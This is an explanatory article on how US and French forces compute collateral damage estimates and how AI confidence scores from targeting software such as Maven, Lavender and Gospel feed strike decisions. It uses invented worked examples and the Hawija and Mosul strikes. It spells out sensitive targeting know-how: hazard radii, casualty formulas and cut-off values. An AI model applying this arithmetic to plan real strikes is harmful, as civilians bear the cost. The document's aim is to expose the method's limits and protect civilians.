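# Collateral damage estimates and AI confidence scores in targeting: how they are made and how commanders should read them

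## The strike decision and the two numbers

A collateral damage estimate (CDE) is a forecast, made before an attack, of the harm that a given weapon used in a given way would do to civilians and civilian objects. US forces were already preparing these estimates by a standard method in 2009. A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to its own output, such as the label it gives a building in a drone image. The scores come from software that searches imagery, intercepted communications and other data for possible targets. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike may see both numbers, and can easily misread either one or the two together.

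In an invented case, software analysing drone footage flags a two-storey building on the edge of a town as an enemy command post, with a score of 0.94. A targeting cell then estimates the collateral damage from striking it with one guided bomb as "low". The score does not necessarily mean that the building is 94 per cent certain to be a command post, and "low" does not necessarily mean that the bomb will hurt few or no civilians, though a newcomer would probably read them that way.

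The score amounts to a 94 per cent chance only if somebody has tested the system and found that about 94 in every 100 of its labels at that score are correct. Even then, "command post" is a hard label to confirm because it describes what a building is used for. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can detect, from its functional ones, which are what the target does and how. According to the doctrine, functional characteristics are hard to establish because observers mostly cannot see them directly and have to reason their way to a plausible conclusion, sometimes with a good deal of speculation. A camera can record antennas, parked vehicles and people coming and going, but the claim that officers direct a battle from inside is an inference. The score also doesn't show how old the footage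 is, whether the officers have since moved out, whether families live upstairs, or whether any other source supports the label.

"Low" has a technical meaning too. The US Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, describes a method with five levels. At the simplest level, an analyst measures a set distance, called the collateral effects radius, from the edge of the target. If a known house, school or other civilian object lies within that distance, the estimate is "high"; otherwise it is "low". At later levels, "low" may apply only to a particular weapon, fuze or direction of approach. Analysts calculate casualties only at the fifth level. A "low" estimate is therefore based on what lies near the target on a map, and does not account for passers-by nobody knew about or for a bomb that malfunctions or lands in the wrong place.

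### From finding a target to approving an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for operations in which more than one service takes part in targeting, divides targeting into six phases. The phases can overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one. For the hypothetical building, the phases would run roughly as follows.

| Phase | Who does most of the work | What happens to the building |
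| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander | The commander sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and who may validate them |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence analysts, then a validation board | Analysts open a folder on the building, describe its function and select aimpoints; the board checks it against the commander's guidance and the law |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Targeting officers | They match a weapon to the building and estimate the collateral damage |
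| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander and planners | The commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets; planners assign aircraft and munitions |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | The unit making the attack | The unit plans the strike and confirms that the earlier decisions still hold |
| 6. Combat assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | They assess the damage to the target and to anything else |

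The intelligence analyst is responsible for identifying what the building is. If the commander thinks a target is at high risk of mischaracterisation, or may serve civilians as well as the enemy, the wider intelligence agencies can review the analyst's work in an optional step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, since that would leave too few analysts for the risky ones. They add that the agencies' replies do not limit the commander's authority to strike, and that vetting is meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, not to make the agencies share in them. A building that was noticed mainly because of a software label seems a natural candidate for vetting.

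Targeting officers work out which weapon, and how much of it, will produce the effect the commander wants, which doctrine calls weaponeering. Trained and certified staff then prepare the collateral damage estimate; the Joint Staff briefing outlines a forty-hour course that ends in an examination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) covers both this method and the no-strike list, the database of protected places such as hospitals and schools. An estimate applies to one pairing of weapon and target under stated conditions. The manual warns staff against applying it to other circumstances, because quite small changes in the targeting can alter the expected effects. If the aircraft arrives with a different bomb from the one in the estimate, a "low" estimate no longer applies to the strike.

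The legal adviser, a judge advocate in US forces, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when and how it may use force. The adviser does this throughout the process, from the validation of a target to the final recommendation. The commander makes the decision unless the expected collateral damage exceeds criteria set for the theatre of operations, in which case the decision passes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state explicitly that nobody is to decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty estimates alone.

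### Planned and fleeting targets

How much of this the staff do, and how thoroughly, depends on the time available. In deliberate targeting, they know of the target early enough to plan for it. Some planned targets have a scheduled hour of attack. Others are on call, meaning the staff have prepared the strike and are waiting for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting deals with opportunities that arise too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to assume that buildings fall under deliberate targeting and vehicles under dynamic. The planning cycle can accommodate most mobile targets, and a building first noticed this morning may be a dynamic target if the people inside are about to leave.

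Dynamic targeting has its own sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the "find" step, a sensor detects something that might be a target. In the "fix" step, analysts establish exactly where it is and make a positive identification (PID), the finding from observation and analysis that it is the intended target. They then track it. In the "target" step, and not before, the staff validates it against the law and the commander's guidance, chooses a weapon, estimates the collateral damage and obtains a decision. If the analysts lose track of it along the way, they will probably have to fix it again.

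The Joint Staff briefing shows a shorter version of the same process for Afghanistan. A unit requested a strike. Targeting cells worked together on the collateral damage estimate and consulted the intelligence agencies "when necessary". Someone then briefed a commander, who approved or refused the strike, and the decision went back to everyone involved.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour for planned and dynamic targets, but accept that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. They add that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete every step itself, with a much shorter approval process. If the invented building were a planned target, analysts would have been adding to its folder for weeks, and the software's label would be one item among many. If the label appeared an hour ago, the folder may contain little else,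 and the commander has to rely more on the 0.94 when staff have had less time to check it.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

The program in the example is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate handwritten decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead. The US military's Maven Smart System is a current example. Wood and colleagues also describe two systems that Israel uses. Lavender ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human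 operator must approve every strike that follows from a Gospel recommendation.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, carries out the attack itself. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) reproduces the draft definition that a United Nations expert group was discussing in November 2024. Under that draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and other technology so that it can identify or select a target, and engage it, with no human intervening in those tasks. The dividing line is therefore the engagement. A system that finds a building, ranks it above fifty others and suggests a bomb is still a decision-support system as long as a person has to order the attack.

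People often take comfort from that line because they expect a human to catch the software's mistakes. Dorsey argues that this underrates how far a recommendation shapes the decision that follows it. Wood and colleagues partly agree that systems that nominate targets can let people hand over the most serious part of the judgement, even where the choice formally remains theirs. But they complicate the usual ranking of these tools by danger, noting that a program that only processes intelligence can make exactly the same error as one that nominates targets, and just as badly. The difference is in what people do with the output. Both arguments concern risk and do not measure how often officers defer to a machine, but they show why following a procedure in which a human decides is not enough to establish that the result is sound.

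### Three legal duties

Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply to the commander's decision. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty to take feasible precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is practicable to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. The main treaty text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which covers proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 and precautions in Article 57. In the invented case, the commander must have grounds to treat the building as a military objective, must weigh the expected civilian harm in and around it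 against the military advantage of destroying it, and must consider whether checking the target again, waiting or using a different weapon would spare civilians.

### What each number is about

A confidence score concerns what the target is, while a collateral damage estimate concerns what the weapon would do around it. The people who prepare the estimate take the identification as settled, as the order of work shows. Dynamic targeting produces positive identification in the "fix" step and the estimate two steps later. The Joint Staff briefing presents the method as five questions to answer before an attack. The first is whether the officer can positively identify the object. The other four, which presuppose a yes, cover which civilians and civilian objects are within the weapon's reach, whether a different weapon or method would reduce the harm, how many civilians the attack would injure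 or kill, and whether that harm is excessive and the decision should go to a higher level.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe positive identification as the product of observation and analysis, by means that include visual recognition and electronic sensors. The 2009 briefing sets a stricter standard, which is reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. A model's score of 0.94 can be evidence for positive identification in either sense, but it cannot replace the finding itself. This is especially true in the second sense, because the model has only scored a label, not whether the object is a legitimate target.

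The dependence matters most when the label is wrong. At the simplest level, analysts measure the collateral effects radius from the target's edge, so they look for civilians outside the building. The Joint Staff briefing requires them to count civilians who work inside a target with both military and civilian uses, but they can do this only if someone has recognised both uses. If a block of flats is mislabelled as a command post, the estimate leaves out its residents.

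Suppose, hypothetically, that the confidence score does behave as a probability, and that a force strikes a hundred buildings, each with a score of 0.94 and a collateral damage estimate of "low". About six of them are not command posts. If twenty people live in each of those six and the bombs kill them all, 120 civilians die in buildings that the force hit as intended. None of them were counted in the estimates, and a more careful estimate of the surroundings would not have included them. Raising the score from 0.94 to 0.99 would not reduce the blast that reaches the house next door.

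If the commander doubts the label, the estimate is also in doubt. The Joint Staff briefing lists facilities whose function is unknown among the civilian objects that analysts must look for, in the same category as housing and markets. If the analyst withdraws the label "command post" and has no other to replace it, the building changes from the target to one of the objects the estimate is meant to help protect, and the "low" estimate must also be withdrawn.

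## How a collateral damage estimate is worked out

The US rules for preparing an estimate are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) (CJCSI 3160.01B), which the Pentagon released under freedom-of-information law. The 2009 edition merged two directives from 2007, one on estimating damage and one on protected places, and later editions have followed every few years. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cites edition C, of April 2018, which the trade publication Defense Daily describes as classified. A 2024 notice cites edition D, of May 2021. The newest edition in public references is E, of 31 July 2024, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite in the current syllabus for the analysts' course. The 2015 text shows how the method works, but some of its thresholds and approval rules may have changed.

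### The five questions

The 2015 edition keeps the earlier briefing's five questions, slightly reworded. In order, they cover identifying the target, the civilians within the weapon's reach, ways to reduce the harm, the likely number of casualties, and whether that harm is excessive and the decision has to go to a higher authority. The second question also covers human shields and chemical and environmental hazards.

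The Joint Chiefs of Staff rewrote the first question in 2015 because identifying the target is mainly other people's job. The analyst confirms that they have done it, and stops if they have not. The Joint Chiefs add in a footnote that, based on feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, but if they are right, most incidents come from an error that the other four questions can't catch.

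The fifth question has two parts: whether the harm would be excessive, and whether the decision must be sent up the chain of command. Staff can answer the second part by comparing the calculated casualty figure with a limit, but the commander still has to judge whether the harm is excessive. The Joint Chiefs' instructions for level 5 repeat only the second part.

### How analysts draw the hazard area

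The collateral effects radius combines how far the warhead's harmful effects reach with how far from the intended point the weapon may land.

The second component combines the delivery error and the target location error. The delivery error is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 per cent of the munitions should land. The target location error is the radius within which the target's true position lies 90 per cent of the time. Analysts square the two errors, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. If the delivery error were 3 metres and the location error 4 metres, the total error would be 5 metres. A joint technical group on munitions effectiveness calculates the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and rounds them up.

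The analyst draws the radius on the map around the target or the aimpoint to mark the collateral hazard area. If no known civilian object is inside the area, the result is "low" and the estimate is finished. If the result is "high" at levels 1 to 4, the analyst moves to the next level, which usually means choosing a more precise or less destructive way to attack and drawing a smaller area. Only level 5 can produce a final "high".

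| Level | What the analyst adds | Risk accepted at the edge of the area | What "low" permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Initial analysis | The target's outline and surroundings, but no particular weapon | Under 10 per cent probability of a serious wound to a standing, unprotected person | Almost any conventional US weapon |
| 2. General analysis | A precision-guided weapon, with either a single warhead or a cluster of small ones | The same | Most guided weapons of that type |
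| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A particular warhead and fuze | The same | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius, under the stated conditions |
| 4. Refined analysis | The construction of nearby buildings | Under 1 per cent fractional structural damage from blast | That warhead, normally set to explode inside the target or underground |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The number of people in each affected place | No fixed limit; staff compare the casualty estimate with the cut-off value | An attack within any restriction on timing |

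The 10 per cent figure applies to one person in a summer-weight uniform, standing in the open at the edge of the area. "Serious" means a wound that needs treatment at a medical facility. The chance that the attack will hurt somebody can be higher than 10 per cent. If ten people stood at the edge, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious wound, the chance of at least one such wound would be about 65 per cent. People further away, or behind walls, would generally be safer.

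### Working through the first four levels

Level 1 takes the most work. The analyst confirms the identification, marks the target's outline on an image, checks that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and asks whether the place also serves civilians. If the image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. The analyst may ignore a small building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house with no roof.

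Some targets go to level 5 no matter how far they are from other buildings. A dual-use facility, which has both military and civilian functions or has civilians running it, always requires a casualty estimate. The analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence supports a more specific breakdown. A casualty estimate is also required when people are being used as human shields unwillingly or unknowingly, or when planners cannot avoid a chemical or environmental hazard.

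The suspected command post from the opening example shows how the radius shrinks. The distances are invented because the real radii are on a password-protected page of a classified network. A two-storey family house stands beside the command post, with its nearest wall 32 metres from the aimpoint.

At level 1, the radius has to be large enough for nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. If it is 500 metres, it includes the house and probably much of the neighbourhood, and the estimate is "1 high". Level 2 limits the attack to guided weapons, but the analyst uses the largest radius for the type because nobody has chosen a warhead yet. If that radius is 300 metres, it still includes the house. At level 3, the staff choose a small warhead with a delay fuze, so that it explodes inside the command post and the walls stop many of the fragments. The radius falls to 100 metres, but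 the house is still inside it.

The first three levels estimate the danger to a person in the open, mostly from fragments, while level 4 estimates blast damage to buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff justify this by assuming that civilians will be indoors, where a collapsing structure is the main danger. They concede that the method has no measurements for debris thrown by the blast, although operations have shown such debris to be a significant hazard. Someone in a garden 50 metres from the aimpoint would be inside the level 3 radius but outside a level 4 radius of 40 metres. The analyst must still use the larger radius to count people in a recognised outdoor place, such as a park or a stadium, but the estimate might leave out people who happen to be outside elsewhere.

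The Joint Chiefs also describe the level 4 limit in two different ways. Their overview sets it at less than 1 per cent fractional structural damage, which limits how much of a building the blast may damage. Their detailed instructions refer instead to a less than 1 per cent probability of such damage, which limits how likely the damage is. Anyone explaining the number to a commander would need the technical group's definition.

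The analyst must also classify how nearby buildings are constructed, because a weak wall fails further from the explosion than a strong one. If the type is unknown, the table supplies an average value, which may be too small for an unusually flimsy house. Where construction varies, the analyst can cautiously apply the weakest type to the whole area or assess each building separately. The commander should be told which method the analyst used.

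In the example, the 40-metre radius covers about half of the house, so the estimate is "4 high" and goes to level 5. If the house had stood 45 metres away, the estimate would have been "4 low", and nobody would have had to calculate casualties.

Planners have five approved ways to reduce the harm. Besides using a delay fuze, they can explode the weapon in the air, which reduces the blast on buildings but spreads more fragments among people outside. They can choose the direction of approach, because most fragments fly forwards. They can also move the aimpoint away from the civilian object, or take account of a wall or another building that shields it. Each restriction can make the attack harder to carry out or expose the aircrew to more danger. Restrictions accumulate as the levels rise, so a "4 low" may depend on a particular warhead and fuze working as planned, while a "1 low" hardly depends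 on the weapon at all.

### Calculating casualties at level 5

At level 5, the analyst lists every civilian building or outdoor place that the final radius reaches and calculates a figure for each:

**Casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

Analysts calculate the affected area by multiplying together the building's length, its width, its number of floors and the fraction of the building inside the radius. They estimate that fraction by eye or with a tool and round it to the nearest 5 per cent.

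Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table that each regional command fills in for the countries it covers, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The released template lists types of place, from village houses and apartment blocks to schools, restaurants and stadiums, but its density columns are blank. The densities are based on local habits for each type of place, not on a count of the people inside a particular building. If troops on the ground or observers know more about a building, the analyst should use their information.

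The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a civilian building, analysts divide the radius in half. If any part of the building lies within the inner half, the factor is 1.0, which counts everyone in the affected area as a likely casualty. If only the outer half reaches the building, the factor is 0.25. The factor is always 1.0 for people outdoors or in a dual-use target.

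The house in the example has two floors, each 50 by 30 feet, for a total of 3,000 square feet. Half of it is inside the radius, so the affected area is 1,500 square feet. The densities, again invented, are 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day. The house begins at 32 metres, in the outer half of the 40-metre radius, so the factor is 0.25.

- At night: 1.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the analyst reports as 2.
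- By day: 1.5 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.75, which the analyst reports as 1.

The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for all the buildings, includes any human shields and any casualties from chemical or flood hazards, and only then rounds the total up to a whole number. The total combines deaths and injuries, so an estimate of 2 could mean two deaths, two injuries or one of each.

### What happens when one input changes

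The commander in this example has a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) of 1. Only the night estimate exceeds it, so the analyst reports "5 low" with the restriction "Day attack only". The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Input changed | Night estimate | Day estimate | Result with an NCV of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.5, reported as 2 | 0.75, reported as 1 | Low, day attack only |
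| Casualty factor of 1.0 | 6 | 3 | High |
| Three times the population density | 4.5, reported as 5 | 2.25, reported as 3 | High |
| 30 per cent of the house affected, not 50 | 0.9, reported as 1 | 0.45, reported as 1 | Low at any hour |
| A second identical house | 3 | 1.5, reported as 2 | High |

The density could triple in an afternoon if a family took in relatives from a district under bombardment, and the house would look the same from above. The affected fraction also matters. If an analyst judged that the radius covered 30 per cent of the house, the restriction to daytime would no longer apply.

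One decision can also change several inputs. If the bomb cannot carry a delay fuze, the analyst must go back to the invented level 3 radius of 100 metres. The whole house then lies within the inner 50 metres, so the affected fraction rises to 1.0 and the casualty factor also rises. The estimate becomes 12 by night and 6 by day, although the target, the house and its residents are the same.

Because the estimate is this sensitive, commanders have reason to ask for the worksheet as well as the result. Rounding up adds some caution, but it can't correct for a population density that is a third of the true figure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say staff must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and that analysts must brief the commander on its assumptions.

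### How the cut-off value changes the label

Under the 2015 rules, the Secretary of Defense or the President sets the NCV for an operation. If they give no guidance, the regional commander may set one. An estimate at or below the NCV is "low", and one above it is "high". If the estimate is above the NCV only at certain times, the analyst can keep the label "low" by restricting the attack to other times, as in the example. By default, "day" runs from the start of morning nautical twilight to the end of evening nautical twilight, so it includes some time before sunrise and after sunset.

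If the estimate exceeds the NCV under every available condition, the target becomes "5 high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. At any hour, the house in the example would make the strike "high" with an NCV of 0 and "low" with an NCV of 2.

At level 5, the meaning of "low" changes from "the hazard area is clear of known civilian objects" to "few enough casualties are expected for a particular chain of command to decide without going higher". A strike estimated to cause eight casualties would be "low" where the NCV was ten. The commander in the opening example therefore needs to know the level as well as the label and, at level 5, the number of expected casualties.

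These rules may no longer apply in this form. Defense Daily reports that the US removed the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, and the merits of such a value are disputed. Knowing how the NCV worked still helps in reading estimates from earlier operations and in understanding any similar limit a commander sets.

### Estimates under time pressure

Certified analysts in an operations centre make full estimates. When a target may disappear within minutes, the people nearest to the attack can make a field estimate instead. They are usually a controller directing aircraft from the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew. They normally give it by voice, and someone should write it down for later review.

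The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They want the people making the estimate to use the same concepts and tables as the analysts, with at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. Field estimates do not normally include level 4, because classifying the construction of nearby buildings takes time and intelligence. In the example, the house is well inside the level 3 radius of 100 metres, so an observer could look for a weapon with a smaller radius, wait for a better opportunity or ask an operations centre for a full analysis. Reporting the strike as "low" because there was no time for level 4 would misuse the method.

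Delay can also do harm, so the Joint Chiefs do not want staff to use the method as the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful military target. Nor does the method limit a commander's right of self-defence. A unit under fire may have to act on less information than a staff planning next week's strikes.

Moving vehicles are harder to assess because the estimate depends on the distance to the nearest civilian object when the weapon explodes, not when the commander approves the attack. Staff have to allow for the vehicle's speed, the delay before launch and the weapon's time of flight. In one approved technique, the analyst draws the radius around houses along the expected route rather than around the target. This marks the stretches of road where hitting the vehicle would make the estimate "high". If the staff are reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside those stretches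 when the weapon explodes, the estimate is "low".

### What software can take over

Much of this work is measuring distances, looking up values and multiplying, which software can do quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two tools for it in 2009, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The 2015 method works with or without such tools.

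Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, includes a collateral concern check in its tools. The geometry of this check is easy to automate. Given a target outline and a radius, a program can draw the hazard area, search a database for recorded places inside it and measure the distance to the nearest one. With the right tables, it could also work through several warheads, fill in the level 5 worksheet and compare the total with a limit. Automating these steps should reduce arithmetic mistakes and make options easier to compare, which could well benefit civilians when time is short.

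If a search of the no-strike database finds nothing near a target, the database may just be incomplete. The core categories of the US no-strike list include hospitals, schools, dams, refugee camps and religious buildings, but not ordinary homes. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to examine imagery for civilian objects that are not on the list. A program that searched only the core list could miss a family house beside a command post, even if every entry were accurate.

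Positions can also be wrong. Automated tools need accurate coordinates, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some standard image sources, including those with five- and ten-metre resolution, are too imprecise for reliable results. In the example, a ten-metre error could place the wall of the house 42 metres from the aimpoint instead of 32. The program would then find nothing within the 40-metre radius and return "4 low" without calculating casualties.

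Analysts may judge by hand whether another building would shield a house from the explosion, or they may use a program. Common line-of-sight tools can check whether a building stands in the way, but they may not reproduce what a particular warhead and fuze would do, so the Joint Chiefs require the munitions group to accredit such tools. Shielding matters at level 5 because the analyst leaves a shielded building out of the casualty estimate.

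Other inputs remain assumptions, however fast the program runs. Someone has to decide what each building is for, whether people live there and what its walls are made of. The number of occupants comes from a density table of typical figures, so it is still an estimate even when the program's arithmetic is correct. The program also cannot confirm that the target is a command post.

### The French version

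France uses a closely related method. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, sets out the same five levels and describes the method as fully interoperable with that of the United States and NATO. Its level 2 assessment depends on the size of the target as well as the precision of the weapon. The US version also did in 2009, but the Joint Chiefs had removed the minimum-size analysis by 2015.

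The French doctrine ties each estimate level, from 1 to 5, to a level of command. At higher estimate levels, a more senior authority decides and weapons are more restricted. In the US instruction, the main rule for referring decisions to a higher authority depends on the level 5 result.

The French and US methods also set the accepted risk differently. The French defence staff choose a probability of injuring or killing civilians, such as 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent, and can change it from one theatre to another. CICDE describes that risk as constant from level 1 to level 4, because tighter restrictions on the weapon compensate for civilians being closer. The US method fixes its limit at 10 per cent for the first three levels and then switches to structural damage, and the Joint Chiefs describe a "4 low" with a guided weapon as carrying a slightly elevated risk. A French "low" and an American "low"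 may therefore mean different risks to people nearby, even at the same level. An officer who receives an ally's estimate should ask which percentage the ally's staff used.

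## What the estimate leaves out and how it compares with the harm found

The estimate for the invented command post was "5 low", with an attack allowed only by day and one casualty expected. It assumes that the bomb works, nobody is passing by, and nothing else in the building explodes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list these assumptions in their 2015 instruction and tell analysts and commanders not to mistake the values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

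Although the estimate is described as conservative, most of what analysts leave out would add casualties. Some inputs are conservative, such as the rounded-up radii and the higher casualty factor, and the density tables can also give too high a figure, for instance in a district that most residents have fled. But a commander can't tell from the worksheet whether these overestimates make up for the omissions.

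### The exclusions and their effect on the number

| What the estimate omits | Which way the number errs | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunctions and unknown delivery errors | Usually too low, but too high if the bomb fails to explode | A bomb that loses its guidance hits a house outside the hazard area |
| Passers-by and passing cars | Too low | A minibus with nine people goes past as the bomb lands |
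| Secondary explosions | Too low, sometimes by a great deal | Ammunition in the cellar explodes and brings down the street |
| Ground unlike the assumed rolling terrain and soft soil | Too low on flat, open ground; uncertain elsewhere | Fragments fly further than the radius in the table |
| Changes since the last image | Either way | The family next door has left, or another has moved in |
| A wrong identification | Too low | The "command post" is a block of flats, and nobody has counted the residents |

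The delivery error covers only 90 per cent of bombs that work properly, so about one in ten of these should land further out. Analysts also assume that a guided weapon is about as accurate against a moving vehicle as against a building. If it is less accurate, the radius they use for the vehicle is too small.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude passers-by from the estimate because planners cannot predict their presence with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs recommend studying the daily routine of the people who use an area (its "pattern of life") so that a force can avoid the times and places where civilians gather. This helps with regular gatherings such as a market or Friday prayers, but it doesn't help planners predict when a minibus will pass.

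Secondary explosions happen when a bomb sets off something else, such as a weapons cache or a vehicle's fuel tank. According to the Joint Chiefs, nobody can measure or predict them consistently, so analysts leave them out of the estimate and commanders have to keep the extra risk in mind. The estimate is therefore least reliable for targets such as ammunition stores and bomb factories, which forces often attack because of the explosives inside.

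The Joint Chiefs warn that on flat, open ground the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one. If it were 120 metres rather than 100, the hazard area would be 44 per cent larger, and an analyst using the published radius would leave out a house 110 metres away. Desert, jungle and hard soil can also change a weapon's effects, and the instruction leaves commanders to consider those changes themselves.

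Every input can go out of date. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable", and one response is the rule that analysts must warn the commander about imagery more than 90 days old. An image taken 89 days ago needs no such warning, even if the front line has since moved and thousands of people have fled into the town.

Staff need not prepare an estimate for some weapons, including tank guns, heavy machine guns, and the cannon and small rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds scatter, not from the explosive effects of a single warhead. The attacker must still follow the law, including the rule on proportionality. A commander approving a helicopter attack may see no casualty figure simply because staff were not required to calculate one.

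The casualty estimate also leaves out harm that comes later. If planners cannot keep the damage away from a pylon that carries electricity to civilians, and nothing else of concern is nearby, the result is "5 low". The pylon has no occupants, so it adds nothing to the estimate, and the level 5 formula has no term for patients in a hospital that loses power.

### When the target is not what analysts think it is

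The last row of the table is probably the most important. In their footnote, the Joint Chiefs blame most incidents on misidentified targets but give no figures. Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, provides a breakdown for Iraq and Afghanistan in *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014). Failed positive identification accounted for 70 per cent of the incidents and weapon malfunction for 22 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, a commander had expected civilian harm and accepted it. If those shares are right, more than nine in ten incidents had causes the estimate does not cover.

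The worksheet for a block of flats mistaken for a command post looks just like the worksheet for a real command post, so a wrong identification is not visible in the estimate. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, point out that a guided bomb's precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm.

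To reduce this risk, a commander has to ask who made the identification, on what evidence, and how recently.

### Hawija and Mosul

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The planners knew there were explosives inside but expected no civilian casualties. The bombs set off far more explosives than the intelligence had indicated, and the blast wrecked the surrounding district, including homes.

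The Dutch government acknowledged in 2019 that about 70 people had died, but could not say how many were civilians and how many were fighters. Researchers from the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Utrecht University, working with Iraqi colleagues, later put the civilian deaths at 85 or more. A Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had too little information of its own. Most of the explosive was already in the factory, so the planners could have estimated the reach of their own bombs correctly and still been wrong about the danger.

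In Mosul two years later, a bomb again set off explosives, but the planners had less time and civilians were inside the target. Defense Daily reconstructs the strike from US military documents. On 17 March 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing from the second floor of a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood, within 65 metres of Iraqi counter-terrorism troops. A US aircraft dropped a single 558-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

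Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know that over 100 civilians were inside. His staff had not made even an informal estimate just before the attack. He said this was because the snipers were an immediate threat to the Iraqi troops and the analysis of local routines had indicated a low probability of civilians in the building. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated, concluded that Richardson would have refused the strike if he had known how many people were there.

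The strike director said other weapons were available, listing a smaller bomb and versions of the standard bombs designed to cause less collateral damage, but said the targeting cell usually reserved those versions for strikes on places such as schools, mosques and hospitals. John Emery, a scholar who has written about collateral damage software, told Defense Daily that the US had been negligent. He said it should have made a proper estimate and used the smallest possible munition, even if that meant the snipers might survive.

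Emery is right that the staff skipped a step, but an estimate based on the same information might not have prevented the deaths. Staff who believed the building held only snipers would have looked for civilians around it. The delayed fuze made the bomb explode inside the target, where the civilians were. No level of the method would have accounted for the planted explosives. The staff lacked information about who and what was in the building, and without surveillance they had little means of getting it.

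### How accurate the estimates have been

The best-known figure on accuracy also comes from McNeal, who reports that less than 1 per cent of pre-planned operations that went through the US method resulted in collateral damage. The figure excludes hurried decisions like the one in Mosul. Outsiders cannot check it because McNeal gives percentages without a list of strikes. It also does not show whether level 5 casualty estimates were close to the real numbers.

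It also depends on the force finding out whom it hurt, because the more civilian deaths it misses, the more accurate its estimates appear. If a force carries out 1,000 strikes expecting no civilian casualties, and 50 of them kill civilians but it confirms only ten of those, it will record a failure rate of 1 per cent when the true rate was 5 per cent.

The US military has also not systematically compared its estimates with results. *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, a 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily, stated that the estimation process had never been calibrated with real-world data to test its accuracy. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote it, had worked on a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that called for such data. In early 2021 he told Defense Daily that nothing had happened because nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for this work and it had no dedicated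 funds.

The US Air Force stated in 2019 that the services had to use a software tool called DCiDE to estimate collateral damage from conventional weapons. The Pentagon had published nothing on whether the tool helped to reduce civilian casualties, and Lewis told Defense Daily that "we don't really have an answer".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff made several technical changes to the method in 2015, drawing on experience from operations in Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria. But an organisation can correct a radius or a procedure without learning how often a "4 low" strike hurts someone. To find that out, staff would have to collect all the strikes with that result, establish independently what happened at each one, and count how many hurt someone. They could then check the casualty estimates at level 5 in the same way.

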